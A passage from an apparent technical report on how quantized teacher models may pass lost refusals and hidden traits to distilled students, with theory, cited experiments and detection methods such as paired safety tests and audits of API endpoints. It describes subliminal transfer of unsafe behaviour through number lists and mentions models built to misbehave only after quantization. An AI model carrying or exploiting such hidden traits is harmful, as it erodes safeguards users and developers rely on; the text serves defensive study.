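The correction was less reliable for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks. In one experiment, FP8 rollouts with the correction performed about as well as bf16. In another, with different training software and larger batches, the KL divergence between the two copies rose above 5 near step 700, and accuracy collapsed. A run with FP8 for both tasks stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as bf16, between 55 and 60 percent.

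In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can send a token to a different expert, which changes the computation much more abruptly than a small error in a weight. Verma found that in a 4-bit AWQ copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 31 percent of tokens went to a different first-choice expert, even though the router was not quantized. Kadadekar and Kaya tested only models without experts, so rounding might affect refusals differently in a large mixture-of-experts teacher.

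Neither Xi and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested whether their trained models still refused harmful requests.

### Verma's warnings about rollouts

Verma judges rollout methods by the per-token KL divergence between the low-precision copy's token probabilities and the original's, with a limit of 0.05.

| Model | What was rounded | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Cache, to FP8 | 7.61 |
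| Qwen3-32B | Weights, to 4 bits with AWQ | 6.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Weights, to 4 bits with AWQ | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | Weights and activations, to 8 bits | 0.0055 |

Verma rejects the first two for reinforcement learning, calls the third risky and accepts the fourth. But no one trained models on these four kinds of rollouts and compared the results. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with an FP8 cache, and its accuracy stayed close to the bf16 baseline. Their outcome may differ because they recalibrated the cache's scales at every training step and used the correction described above.

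The two largest figures are also hard to explain by rounding alone. A KL divergence of 6.86 means the quantized copy typically gave the original's tokens about a thousandth of their original probability. A model that far off could hardly write sensible text, yet other 4-bit AWQ builds score within a few points of their originals on ordinary tests. When Verma ran the same 32-billion-parameter AWQ file in another program, the model produced invalid numbers from the second layer onward. A fault in the software or number format seems more likely. Verma acknowledges that the AWQ file used a different 16-bit format from the original, which may have added to the disagreement.

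The 8-bit figure may not be comparable with the others, because the book describes it as the divergence for the last token only. Verma calls the 8-bit method about 50 times cleaner than AWQ, but the two figures in the table differ by a factor of more than 1,200.

Verma has better evidence on models whose own weights were in low precision during reinforcement learning. After 100 steps of LoRA training, the 4-bit and bf16 versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored within 2.5 points of each other on five mathematics tests. The training method mattered more than the precision. In a 14-billion-parameter model, training all the weights reduced accuracy with extended reasoning on AIME problems from 45.8 percent to 22.2 in bf16 and 35.0 in FP8, while 4-bit LoRA training left it at 46.7. The test has only 30 problems, and the two low scores are averages of three and two runs, respectively.

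### Copying replies and rewarding them

Distillation from a quantized teacher should pass on more of the quantized model's behavior than reinforcement learning on quantized rollouts does. A student distilled from sampled text learns to imitate every reply, so any refusals the teacher loses to quantization will also be missing from the student's training data.

Reinforcement learning usually compares each reply with others to the same prompt. In one common method, the average update is proportional to the average of

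(R − R̄) · ∇ log π(reply),

where R is the reply's reward, R̄ is the average reward for the group, and the last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make the reply more likely. Suppose a low-precision copy writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem and half are correct. Training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If rounding has made the copy open more replies with "Sure", but equally often in correct and wrong solutions, the two effects cancel on average. The trained model has no steady reason to adopt the habit.

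The success or failure of a run with quantized rollouts is therefore weak evidence about whether a quantized teacher is safe. The failures are weak evidence because a student that imitates a teacher's text doesn't need to have written it.

On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch because the student generates the replies. But the teacher's rounding errors directly affect its token scores, and no separate reward corrects them. Verma's unscored AWQ result is the only reported case of this kind.

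### Long answers from very low-bit models

A quantized teacher that seems accurate on short tests may still write poor training data when its answers are long. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse arrangement, using a full-precision teacher to repair a student quantized to fewer than 3 bits per weight. Their measurements partway through the repair show what such a model would write as a teacher.

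The table shows the share of full-precision performance that the low-bit models kept, averaged over three Qwen3 models and two bit widths. The low-bit models had already gone through one round of training to recover from the rounding.

| Test | Typical length of the original's answer (tokens) | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | No written answer | 86% |
| GSM8K, mathematics | About 130 | 56% |
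| MBPP, programming | About 130 | 59% |
| MATH-500, mathematics | About 410 | 27% |
| AMC23, competition mathematics | About 3,200 | 16% |

Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to accumulating errors. Once rounding changes one token, the model generates every later token from different text. In the smallest model at 2.79 bits, 70 percent of MATH-500 answers ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12 percent for the original. The longer tests are also harder, so length may not account for the entire decline.

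Most quantized teachers use 4 bits or more, which usually does much less damage. Still, the result is a reason to test a teacher on answers as long as those it will write, especially for deliberative alignment, which relies on long reasoning about safety rules. Developers can easily filter out answers that repeat themselves, but they may not notice when a long argument has drifted from the rules.

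Training a student only on correct answers doesn't necessarily help it. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) trained a 4-bit student to match a bf16 teacher on text that a bf16 model had written. Removing incorrect solutions from that text changed the student's scores on three benchmarks by −1.4, +0.3 and −0.3 points. The benchmarks tested ability, so they don't show how filtering would affect refusals.

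### Where quantized teachers are already in use

Low-precision rollouts are a standard option in reinforcement learning software. For distillation, the evidence is individual cases, which show that developers use quantized teachers but not how often. One case is the 6-bit Llama teacher. Another is the 4-bit AWQ build of Qwen3-32B that wrote the documents about bears in Tang, Anand and Paulo's experiments on subliminal learning. A developer who buys a teacher's answers through an API may not know what precision the provider uses.

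Quantized models also act as judges, as in Kaya's study, where the judge labeled test results rather than training data. A developer who used a similar model to choose between replies would risk the kind of reversals that Shewale and colleagues measured in reward models.

Some teachers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, were already in low precision when they learned to refuse. A student that learns from gpt-oss in its original MXFP4 format therefore has a 4-bit teacher that has not lost refusals to later rounding. Converting gpt-oss to another 4-bit format would add new rounding errors, so its refusals would need to be tested again.

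## How much of the rounding error a student should learn

For now, we can estimate how much less a student refuses because its teacher was quantized only from theory and from teachers that researchers altered in other ways. The theory is clearest when the student starts from the teacher's original, full-precision weights. In that case, training on the quantized copy's output pulls the student toward the rounded weights, but this doesn't necessarily make it refuse less.

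### Random errors and a fixed one

In the earlier example of a borderline request, rounding raised the probability of a reply that opens with "Sure" from 48 to 51 percent. If a developer samples 100 replies to requests like this, the share that open with "Sure" typically varies by about 5 points by chance, enough to hide the 3-point difference. With 10,000 replies, the share varies by only about 0.5 points, but the 3-point difference remains because the same rounding error affected every reply.

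Collecting more replies therefore makes the student a more accurate copy of the quantized model, faults included.

Across many different prompts, the student's overall refusal rate should reflect the teacher's paired shift rather than its churn. This is an inference from statistics, not a measurement.

### One small training step

The original model's weights form one long list, W. The quantized teacher's weights are W + E, where E is the rounding error, and the student starts with weights W. The matrix J contains the rate at which each output score on the training prompts changes with each weight. If E is small, the teacher's scores differ from the student's initial scores by about JE.

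Suppose training reduces half the squared difference between the two sets of scores. One gradient step of size η then changes the student's weights by

δ = ηJᵀJE,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the step in the same form. The product of δ and E shows whether the student has moved toward the teacher:

E · δ = η(JE) · (JE) = η‖JE‖².

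The right-hand side is a sum of squares times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if, to a first approximation, rounding leaves the scores on the training prompts unchanged. Otherwise, a small enough step moves the student closer to the rounded weights.

The same holds when the student matches token probabilities instead of scores. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) derive this version in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. It has another matrix between Jᵀ and J, but the product still cannot be negative. Training on sampled replies gives the same step on average, with random noise added.

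Cloud and colleagues proved a closely related theorem. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, one small enough step of training on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the prompts. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, point out that this analysis also assumes the teacher is a single training step away from those starting weights. A quantized teacher doesn't meet that assumption, because its error comes from rounding rather than training. The calculation above holds for any small E, so it doesn't need the assumption.

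The remaining assumptions are harder to satisfy in real distillation, which takes many steps and changes J along the way. Four-bit rounding errors may also be too large for a linear approximation, although Kaya found that behavior changed almost in proportion to the error. The result doesn't cover students of a different size, because they have no weights that correspond to the teacher's.

Li, Ying and colleagues tested how much it matters that student and teacher share starting weights, using a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. During training, the student saw no digits or labels and learned only to match some extra outputs of the teacher on random noise. It reached 75 percent accuracy when it started from the teacher's initial weights, but under 10 percent, no better than guessing, when it started from different ones.

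### Why refusals can move either way

Let g again be the gradient of a model's tendency to comply. Rounding changes the teacher's compliance by about g · E, and the training step changes the student's by about g · δ. These two numbers can have opposite signs.

For example, a model might have only two weights and a rounding error E of (0.1, −0.2). Its tendency to comply rises equally with both weights, so g is (1, 1), and rounding changes the teacher's compliance by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. If the training prompts produce a single score that depends only on the first weight, with a sensitivity of 1, then a step of size 0.5 changes the student's weights by (0.05, 0). This raises the student's compliance by 0.05, even though the student has moved closer to a teacher that complies less.

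Traits that a teacher acquired through training are different. Suppose the teacher took one training step to reduce some loss L, so that E = −εh, where h is the gradient of L and ε is the size of the step. The student's own step then changes L by

h · δ = −ηε‖Jh‖²,

which cannot be positive. The student gets better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, even if its prompts have nothing to do with that task. Li, Ying and colleagues derive a version of this result for their digit network. It may explain why a teacher trained on insecure code passes on its misalignment so readily. Quantization doesn't train the teacher to comply or to refuse, so a student of a quantized teacher has no such guarantee in either direction.

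In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) show how much the pattern of the errors can matter, although they quantized students instead of teachers. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on number lists from a teacher that favored pandas. At 16 bits, the probability that the students gave "panda" as their favorite animal was about 54 percent, compared with 17 percent for control students. They then rounded the students to 4 bits with HQQ and NF4, methods that use no sample text.

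HQQ raised the probability to 61 and 67 percent in the two students, while NF4 lowered it to 28 and 30 percent, although the two methods' rounding errors were within 4 percent of each other in size. The controls barely changed. After HQQ's errors were shuffled within each group of 64 weights, the gap between students and controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its size at 16 bits.

Students that learned the preference from text about pandas stayed between 50 and 53 percent under both methods. Developers also train refusals openly, so refusals may be sturdier than a preference learned from numbers. But that is a guess based on one animal and two training seeds, and some of the audited models did lose refusals.

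### What repeated steps add

Training repeats the small step many times. If J stays roughly constant and the student sees the teacher's full token probabilities, the student gradually learns each independent component of the rounding error. After k steps, the share it has learned of one component is

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ,

where λ measures how strongly that component affects the training outputs. If ηλ is 0.1, the student learns almost the whole component in 100 steps. If ηλ is 0.001, it learns about 10 percent. If λ is zero, it learns nothing, however long it trains. Chen, Ding and colleagues derived this formula for a student that learns a single steering vector, and the same algebra applies to weights as long as the linear approximation holds.

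A student should therefore end up with the part of the rounding error that affects the text it trains on. Zhang and Chen define a measure of what this does to some other behavior:

χ = (g · E_visible) / (g · E),

where E_visible is the part of E that a student could reconstruct from the training outputs. In this approximation χ is the transfer ratio of a fully trained student. It is 1 if everything relevant to refusal is visible and 0 if none of it is. In the two-weight example it is −1.

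Zhang and Chen tested the measure, χ, on small image classifiers. They altered a teacher so that it confused trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match only its outputs for handwritten digits. In a small ordinary network, χ was 0.11 and the student acquired 0.41 of the teacher's error rate. In a simulated quantum network the figures were 0.73 and 0.95, and in two convolutional networks both were about zero. The measure ranked the networks correctly but underestimated the transfer in the two networks where it occurred. In separate tests, transfer rose and then fell as Zhang and Chen moved the teacher further from the shared starting weights, so a student doesn't always learn more from a larger error.

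The choice of prompts also affects how much of a teacher's preference a student picks up. Li, Ying and colleagues had a Qwen2.5-7B teacher biased toward cats answer three kinds of prompt, and trained a student on each set of answers. The students named the cat as their favorite animal in 90.8 percent of replies when the prompts were random numbers, 63.1 percent when they were random gibberish and 34.3 percent when they were medical questions, compared with 3.2 percent for an unbiased model. Li, Ying and colleagues attribute this order to the wider range of internal features that unconstrained prompts activate. A simpler explanation is that the facts determine most of a medical answer, which leaves less room for the teacher's preference to influence the wording.

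The theory suggests a high transfer ratio for synthetic alignment data. When the training prompts are harmful requests, the student is trained to match outputs that include refusals, so the part of the rounding error that changes refusal on those prompts is visible by definition. A student trained for long enough should learn most of that change. On prompts about algebra or cooking, much less of it may be visible. Both statements are inferences, since none of the experiments here used a rounded teacher.

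### Noise in both teacher and student

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* describes adding Gaussian noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B before running the usual test with animals and number lists. Averaged over ten random seeds, the noise made the students' shift in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. At first glance, this seems to suggest that rounding would strengthen hidden transfer.

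The standard deviation of the noise was 10 percent of each weight matrix's standard deviation in Gemma and 15 percent in Llama, where the attention weights had to be left without noise. These were the highest levels at which the models could still follow instructions. The noise was similar in size to a quantizer's errors, since a rough calculation for weights with a bell-shaped distribution gives errors of about 10 percent for 4-bit rounding in groups of 64.

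However, the same noisy copy served as both teacher and student. Both models started at W + E, so the student had no noise to learn from the teacher. The teacher differed because a system prompt or steering vector gave it a favorite animal. The noise may have helped by adding arbitrary links between animals and numbers that both models shared.

A quantized teacher with a full-precision student is the opposite case. Only the teacher has the rounding error, and the student might learn that error. The student would lack any arbitrary links that rounding creates in the teacher, which could even weaken the transfer of other traits. The paper lists different noise for different models as an untested variation.

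The closer parallel to the noise experiment is a developer who uses one 4-bit copy as the teacher and trains the student on top of the same copy with QLoRA. That student starts with all of the teacher's rounding error. If the parallel holds, rounding might make it easier for the student to pick up some other trait of the teacher, such as one from a system prompt. But the experiment used random errors, and a quantizer's errors might not have the same effect.

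### How much data hidden transfer needs

In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a system prompt telling it to be evil, had it write only numbers, and trained students on different amounts of its output. Three model judges and five people then labeled the students' answers to 300 prompts.

| Training data | Unsafe answers, model judges (%) | Unsafe answers, people (%) |
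|---|---|---|
| Control, ordinary teacher | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 examples | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0 | 25.3 |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7 | 38.0 |

Although their broader attitudes had changed, the students were about as likely as before to begin their replies to harmful requests with words of refusal such as "Sorry". Hidden transfer of one kind of unsafe behavior therefore doesn't imply transfer of another.

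Small datasets could also transfer the wrong trait. For example, a teacher that preferred tigers might produce a student that preferred lions. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference rose most for the teacher's animal in only 2 of 16 cases, compared with 14 of 16 with 40,000 examples. A developer who tests a quantized teacher on a small pilot dataset could therefore see no shift, or a misleading one, and find a different result in the full run.

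Distinct examples increase transfer more than repeated ones do. When Dong and colleagues kept the total at 60,000 training rows and varied how many were distinct, transfer grew with the number of distinct examples and then leveled off.

Chen, Ding and colleagues explain why sampled text requires so much data. Their teacher's trait was a known steering vector, so they could measure how closely the student's vector matched it. A student that saw the full token probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number lists, while one that saw only the sampled tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands.

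With 500 lists, the student's error was lowest after 100 updates and then grew, whereas with 8,000 lists it kept falling until update 880. Fresh replies to the same 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts did, so the trait was already present in the small dataset, and the obstacle was the randomness of sampling. Repeated training steps recover the components of the vector that barely affect the numbers, but they also amplify the sampling noise in those components. The variance of this noise approaches about 1/(Nλ), where N is the number of tokens, so the components that affect the numbers least need the most data.

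If the same applies to rounding error, a student trained to match a quantized teacher's token probabilities could learn much of the visible error from a modest dataset. A student trained on sampled replies would first learn the components of the error that change the text most. However, the experiment involved a vector of 3,584 numbers, while rounding error spreads over billions of weights. Chen, Ding and colleagues also leave students trained with LoRA or full training to future work.

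### A rough estimate

The simplest way to estimate the student's loss is to multiply the teacher's loss by a transfer ratio. König and colleagues measured ratios from about zero to 0.61 with teachers whose refusals they had deliberately weakened. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rate of the AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 22.7 points, and no Q4_K_M build's rate changed by more than 2.7 points by the judge's count. If every lost refusal becomes compliance, a student of the AWQ build would lose 0 to 14 points, and a student of a Q4_K_M build would lose less than 2.

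A test that gives both students the same prompts needs about

n = 7.85(q − d²)/d²

prompts to detect a difference of d in four experiments out of five, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Here q is the share of prompts on which the two students' labels differ. Kaya's 4-bit builds and their originals differed on 18 percent of prompts in one main test and 17 percent in the other, so 20 percent is a reasonable guess. Detecting 5 points would then take about 620 prompts, and detecting 2 points about 3,900. (The earlier figure of 2,500 for a 2-point difference assumed compliance rates of 6 and 8 percent, at which two students would disagree less often.)

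The table applies the formula to three teachers from the audits, with q at 20 percent.

| Teacher | Teacher's loss (points) | Student's loss at ratio 0.3 | Prompts needed | Student's loss at ratio 0.61 | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 22.7 | 6.8 | 330 | 13.8 | 75 |
| SmolLM3-3B, AWQ | 17.5 | 5.3 | 560 | 10.7 | 130 |
| Largest Q4_K_M change | 2.7 | 0.8 | 24,000 | 1.6 | 5,800 |

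JailbreakBench, with 100 prompts, could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, and StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, only differences of about 7 points or more. Existing tests could therefore detect the damage from a badly affected teacher but would usually miss the damage from a typical one.

These counts leave out the variation between training runs, which adding prompts doesn't reduce. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.1 points, as in Zhang and colleagues' Gemma students, detecting a 2-point effect takes about six runs per teacher. If it is 3 points, detecting the same effect takes more than 35.

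The teacher's loss is uncertain too. If the software change in Kadadekar's audit caused half of the 22.7-point loss, the student would lose at most about 7 points from rounding.

The ratios are an even weaker part of the estimate. König and colleagues weakened refusal by pushing the teacher's activity along the refusal direction on every prompt, including harmless ones, which gave the student a consistent signal to learn. Rounding changes many things at once and may reverse only borderline refusals, leaving much less trace in harmless replies. The ratio of 0.61 also came from a teacher whose attack success rate had risen by 88 points, so applying it to a loss of 2.7 points probably overstates the effect.

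A larger dataset could raise the ratio. König and colleagues used only 1,000 prompts, and Dong and colleagues' results suggest that more data would have transferred more of the rounding error. But a student from another model family might learn less of it.

Zero isn't a firm lower limit either, because a student's compliance can move in the opposite direction from its teacher's. The whole range applies only to harmless training data. If the training data includes the quantized teacher's replies to harmful requests, the student could lose nearly as much of its safety behavior as the teacher did.

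## How to detect a degraded teacher or student

Developers waste the least work if they find a fault in a quantized teacher before it generates any training data. A developer who has the original weights can compare the quantized model with the original directly. If the teacher runs behind an API, the developer sees only text and has to infer which weights produced it.

### Comparing token probabilities

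Verma recommends comparing the quantized teacher with the original before on-policy distillation. The developer runs both on the same sample of real inputs and measures the KL divergence between their probabilities for the K most likely tokens at each position. The quantized copy passes if the average divergence is below a threshold. The two copies don't have to fit in memory together, because the developer can run the original once, save its probabilities and load the quantized copy later.

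The result depends on the number of inputs, the value of K, the threshold and which tokens are averaged. Verma tells developers to fix and report all four, but doesn't suggest values. The limit of 0.05 mentioned earlier was for copies that write text for reinforcement learning, and a teacher may need a different one. The average should leave out text that tools inserted into the conversation, such as log files, because the student doesn't train on it.

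The sample should resemble the text the teacher will handle. For on-policy distillation, that means text written by the student, mistakes included. For ordinary distillation, it means the teacher's own replies. Both copies need the same chat template.

If a teacher passes, it then gets a short trial, either a small evaluation or a brief distillation run, because one average can't capture everything that matters to the student. A trial that measures only task accuracy will miss a change in refusals, and one that uses a small dataset may also miss hidden transfer, as Dong and colleagues' results suggest.

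Averaging the KL divergence between the original and quantized teachers over mostly harmless text can easily hide a loss of refusals. Suppose the original teacher opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90 percent of the time, and the quantized copy does so only 50 percent of the time. If the only alternative is to comply, the KL divergence at that first token is about 0.37. In a 200-token reply with a divergence of 0.01 at every other token, the average is 0.012. If one prompt in 20 is harmful, the average over the whole sample is 0.0101, compared with 0.0100 if the refusals had not changed.

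Close calls are even harder to see, because the divergence is tiny even at the token where the choice flips.

A developer can therefore examine the first few tokens of replies to harmful and borderline requests separately. KL divergence doesn't give the direction of a change, so a better measure for these tokens is the log-odds of refusal,

log(p(refusal) / p(compliance)),

where each p adds up the probabilities of typical openings. In the 90-to-50 example, it falls from 2.2 to 0. This measure misses replies that open with a warning and then comply, as many of Qwen2.5-3B's did in Kaya's tests.

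*Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) tries to use the distance between two copies of a model to calculate an upper limit on the difference in their safety scores, so that a judge has to score only the original. The method gave accurate estimates when Llama-3.1-8B was switched from one inference program to another, but its limits were loose for quantized copies, so a quantized teacher still needs its own safety test.

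### Changes in the wording of refusals

Models tend to refuse with a few stock openings. In Kadadekar's audit, the builds that lost the most refusals also used more varied openings and wrote longer refusals. The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four measures of this drift. The table shows how each measure changed in the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, and how many of the audit's ten dangerous builds it would have caught on its own.

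| Feature of the refusals | Change in the GPTQ build | Dangerous builds caught alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share that use the most common opening | −0.335 | 7 of 10 |
| Distinct openings divided by number of refusals | +0.405 | 9 of 10 |
| Entropy of the openings (how evenly they vary) | +0.319 | 6 of 10 |
| Average length in tokens | +67.9 | Not reported |

The index is a weighted sum,

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄.

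Each φ is the size of one feature's change, rescaled so that the smallest change in the audit is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight w is proportional to how strongly that feature's change correlates with the loss of refusals. Kadadekar treats scores below 0.10 as low risk and scores of 0.40 or more as high risk. The GPTQ build scored 0.43.

All ten dangerous builds scored at least 0.10. Nine were the hidden dangers described earlier, and the tenth lost slightly too much text quality to meet that definition. The index classified 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low-risk, and none of those were dangerous.

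These results come from the same 45 builds that Kadadekar used to set the weights. Leaving out each build in turn and recalculating the weights and ranges gave the same result, but the features and cutoffs still came from all 45 builds. Even without that problem, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 72 percent.

A bigger concern is that the audit identified dangerous builds from keyword counts. Those counts and the index both change with rewording, so they would agree to some extent even if no build had become more compliant. Switching software for the AWQ and GPTQ builds could also have altered their openings.

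The index could also miss a real drop in refusals. Suppose the original model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, always with the same opening, and the quantized copy refuses only 40, with that same opening and the same average length. Three of the index's four features would not change, and the fourth, the number of distinct openings per refusal, would rise only from 1/80 to 1/40.

To calculate the index, a developer needs both copies' replies to harmful requests, and a judge model could score those replies directly. The index is therefore more useful as an extra warning than as a way to avoid safety tests, and Kadadekar says that a low score doesn't certify a build as safe. The index's weights also need recalculating for models with 13 billion parameters or more, which includes most teachers. Kadadekar looked for public data to test the index on and found no release with the raw refusals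 of several compressed copies of one model.

### A paired safety test

The most direct check is to give both copies the same harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and harmless requests, with an 8-bit copy as the baseline. The test uses the same software, system prompt and sampling settings planned for generating the data.

Kaya's test, the exact McNemar test, uses only the prompts on which the verdict changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 4-bit copy stopped complying with 54 jailbreak prompts and started complying with 13. If quantization had no overall effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests.

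A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a teacher hasn't degraded, because the test may have had too few prompts to detect a shift. Kaya counted a build as equivalent to its original only when the 90 percent interval for the shift lay within 5 points of zero. Llama-3.2-3B met this standard in the forced-start test with the judge's labels, which gave an interval of −3.0 to +3.0. Human labels on far fewer replies gave an interval of −9.1 to +10.7, so the same build did not qualify. A 5-point margin may be too wide for a teacher, since a steady shift of 4 points would appear throughout the training data it generates.

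The harmless requests should include some that resemble attacks, because those were the only ones that 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B became more likely to refuse. A developer who used only XSTest would have missed the most likely fault in this teacher.

Letting replies finish makes the judge's labels more reliable. In Kaya's study, the judge and the human labeler disagreed on 27.9 percent of replies that hit the length limit and 12.9 percent of those that ended before it. If there is time to read only some replies, the most useful are the pairs on which the judge's label changed, because they determine the estimated shift.

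Developers should run these tests on the quantized file itself, because research cited by Kaya shows that an attacker can build a model that misbehaves only after it is quantized.

### Teachers behind an API

Many providers can offer the same open model at different precisions. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected the advertised precision of 37 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access.

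| Advertised precision | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 2 |
| FP8 | 10 | 5 |
| FP4 | 3 | 5 |
| Not stated | 6 | 4 |

Only four of the 37 endpoints advertised 16-bit weights, and ten stated no precision. A developer who picks an endpoint by price may therefore get a quantized teacher without realizing it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether an endpoint serves the published weights. The auditor collects replies from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt match. Let a be the average number of matches between two replies from the trusted copy, b the average between two from the endpoint, and c the average between one of each. The distance between the two sources is

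a + b − 2c.

If a is 12, b is 14 and c is 11, the distance is 4. If both sources serve the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To see how large the distance could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates it each time.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across alterations that included quantization and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then ran it on 31 endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per test, and it flagged 11 of them. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed any change that would alter a model's output.

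A flag doesn't show that the endpoint is quantized. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, but their replies seemed less varied than the original model's, which different sampling settings could also explain. Nor does a pass show full precision. Together, one of the two providers that disclosed changes, said that it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together.)

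Ordinary differences between honest providers make such tests much harder to use. Providers choose their own sampling settings and sometimes add a system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that these added prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers. Mei and colleagues raised the threshold of Gao and colleagues' test until it no longer flagged such differences. The test then never detected an endpoint that answered 10 percent of 200 requests with a different model. The same happened with the method of *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which needs only one reply per prompt and had earlier detected quantization.

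Mei and colleagues' own test is better at catching a swapped model. It measures how improbable each reply is under the claimed model, adjusts for the endpoint's apparent temperature, and counts the replies that are still too improbable. But it treats FP8 and 4-bit integer weights as legitimate, and with short replies it flagged the FP4 endpoints in at most 1.3 percent of trials. A 4-bit teacher can therefore pass this test.

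Other tests check for reduced precision more directly. *DiFR* (2025) first measured how far FP8 and 4-bit copies of Llama 3.1 8B typically depart from a local bf16 copy. It then compared the tokens that providers of the model chose at temperature 0 with the bf16 copy. Groq came close to bf16, while three other providers diverged more.

The results of such tests depend heavily on the prompt. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen3 model was detectable in 42 percent of its answers to an open-ended prompt. With a prompt that left little room for variation, the figure was 6 percent, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5 percent. The pattern varied between models, so an auditor would need to try several prompts on known copies first.

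*Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit that covered 104 endpoints for a total of $7.20 by asking questions with one-word answers. One of its tests compares each endpoint with other providers of the same model, so it doesn't need a trusted copy of the model. But a quantized endpoint will look normal if most of those providers quantize the model in the same way.

If the provider cooperates, the developer doesn't have to infer the precision from text. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptographic methods to verify a small share of requests, which slows the service by less than 1 percent.

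Public comparisons of providers measure ability rather than safety. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compares providers' endpoints with its own copy of the official weights. On a tool-use test, some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent, while the reference copy scored 37 percent. Much of the variation came from limits on reply length and the handling of tool calls, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model was quantized. Kimi's developers also found widespread differences between outside providers and their own service. Their test suite, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, includes long mathematics problems because short tests can miss damage from quantization.

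An endpoint can also change while the teacher is generating data. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) measured providers again after 13 and 43 days and found changes in quality, although most prices had stayed the same. To catch such changes, a developer can include the same test prompts in every batch. Comparing the answers across batches may be the only check available for a closed model, since it has no public weights to compare against.

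None of these tests shows whether a difference affects refusals. For an open model, the developer can send the paired safety prompts to both the endpoint and a trusted full-precision copy. The comparison includes the effects of the provider's software and hidden prompts as well as its quantization, but all of these would affect the student too.

### Checking the training data

A safety classifier can find the teacher's replies that contain harmful material. Developers should record how many it finds before deleting them, because that count is evidence about the teacher. They should also count the refusals that remain for each kind of harmful request, in case the filter has left too few. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest tracking the share of short, direct refusals as well. All these measurements are more informative when compared with the same measurements of the full-precision teacher's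 replies to a sample of the same prompts.

Cloud and colleagues' experiments showed that classifiers can't find a trait that leaves no visible sign. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* looked for the signal inside the model instead. It took number lists from teachers that preferred particular animals and ran them through the original model, before any training on the lists. The average internal activity they produced did not indicate which animal the teacher preferred.

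The gradients were more informative. For each dataset, the paper calculated

ḡ = average of ∂L/∂h,

where h is the model's internal activity at one layer and L is its prediction loss on the lists. This average shows how the activity would have to change for the model to predict the data better. When a steering vector had given the teacher its preference, ḡ clearly lined up with that vector in Gemma 2B and did so more weakly in Llama 3.1 8B. When a system prompt had created the preference, the gradients revealed nothing in either model.

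Even where the method worked, the signal was too weak to identify the animal without a list of candidate vectors to compare it with. Someone checking for an unknown trait would have no such list.

The developer of a quantized teacher is in a better position, because the question is specifically whether the data weaken refusal. If ∇L is the gradient of the student's training loss with respect to its weights, and g is again the gradient of its tendency to comply, then one training step of size η changes that tendency by about

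−η(g · ∇L).

A developer could estimate how far one training step on the quantized teacher's replies would push the student toward compliance, then do the same for the original teacher's replies to the same prompts. A higher estimate for the quantized teacher's replies would be a warning sign. No one appears to have tested this, and an estimate for one step may not hold over a full training run.

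### Testing the student

The final check compares the student with its matched control. If the original teacher is too large to generate a full control dataset, an 8-bit copy may be an acceptable substitute. Kaya's 8-bit builds showed no clear shift, although those models were small.

The developer can calculate a transfer ratio by testing the students on the same prompts as the teachers. If the quantized teacher passed its safety test but the student is less safe than its control, the cause may be something the teacher's test doesn't measure, such as a change in the style of refusals or a filter that removed too many examples.

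Nief et al. and Budathoki et al. found that changing the system prompt or chat template can hide a problem, so a developer should test both students with the system prompt and chat template used in training and with those that users will encounter. If the student will run in 4 bits, the developer should also test the 4-bit copy, because Masud and Shefa found that quantizing a student could strengthen or weaken a trait it had picked up.

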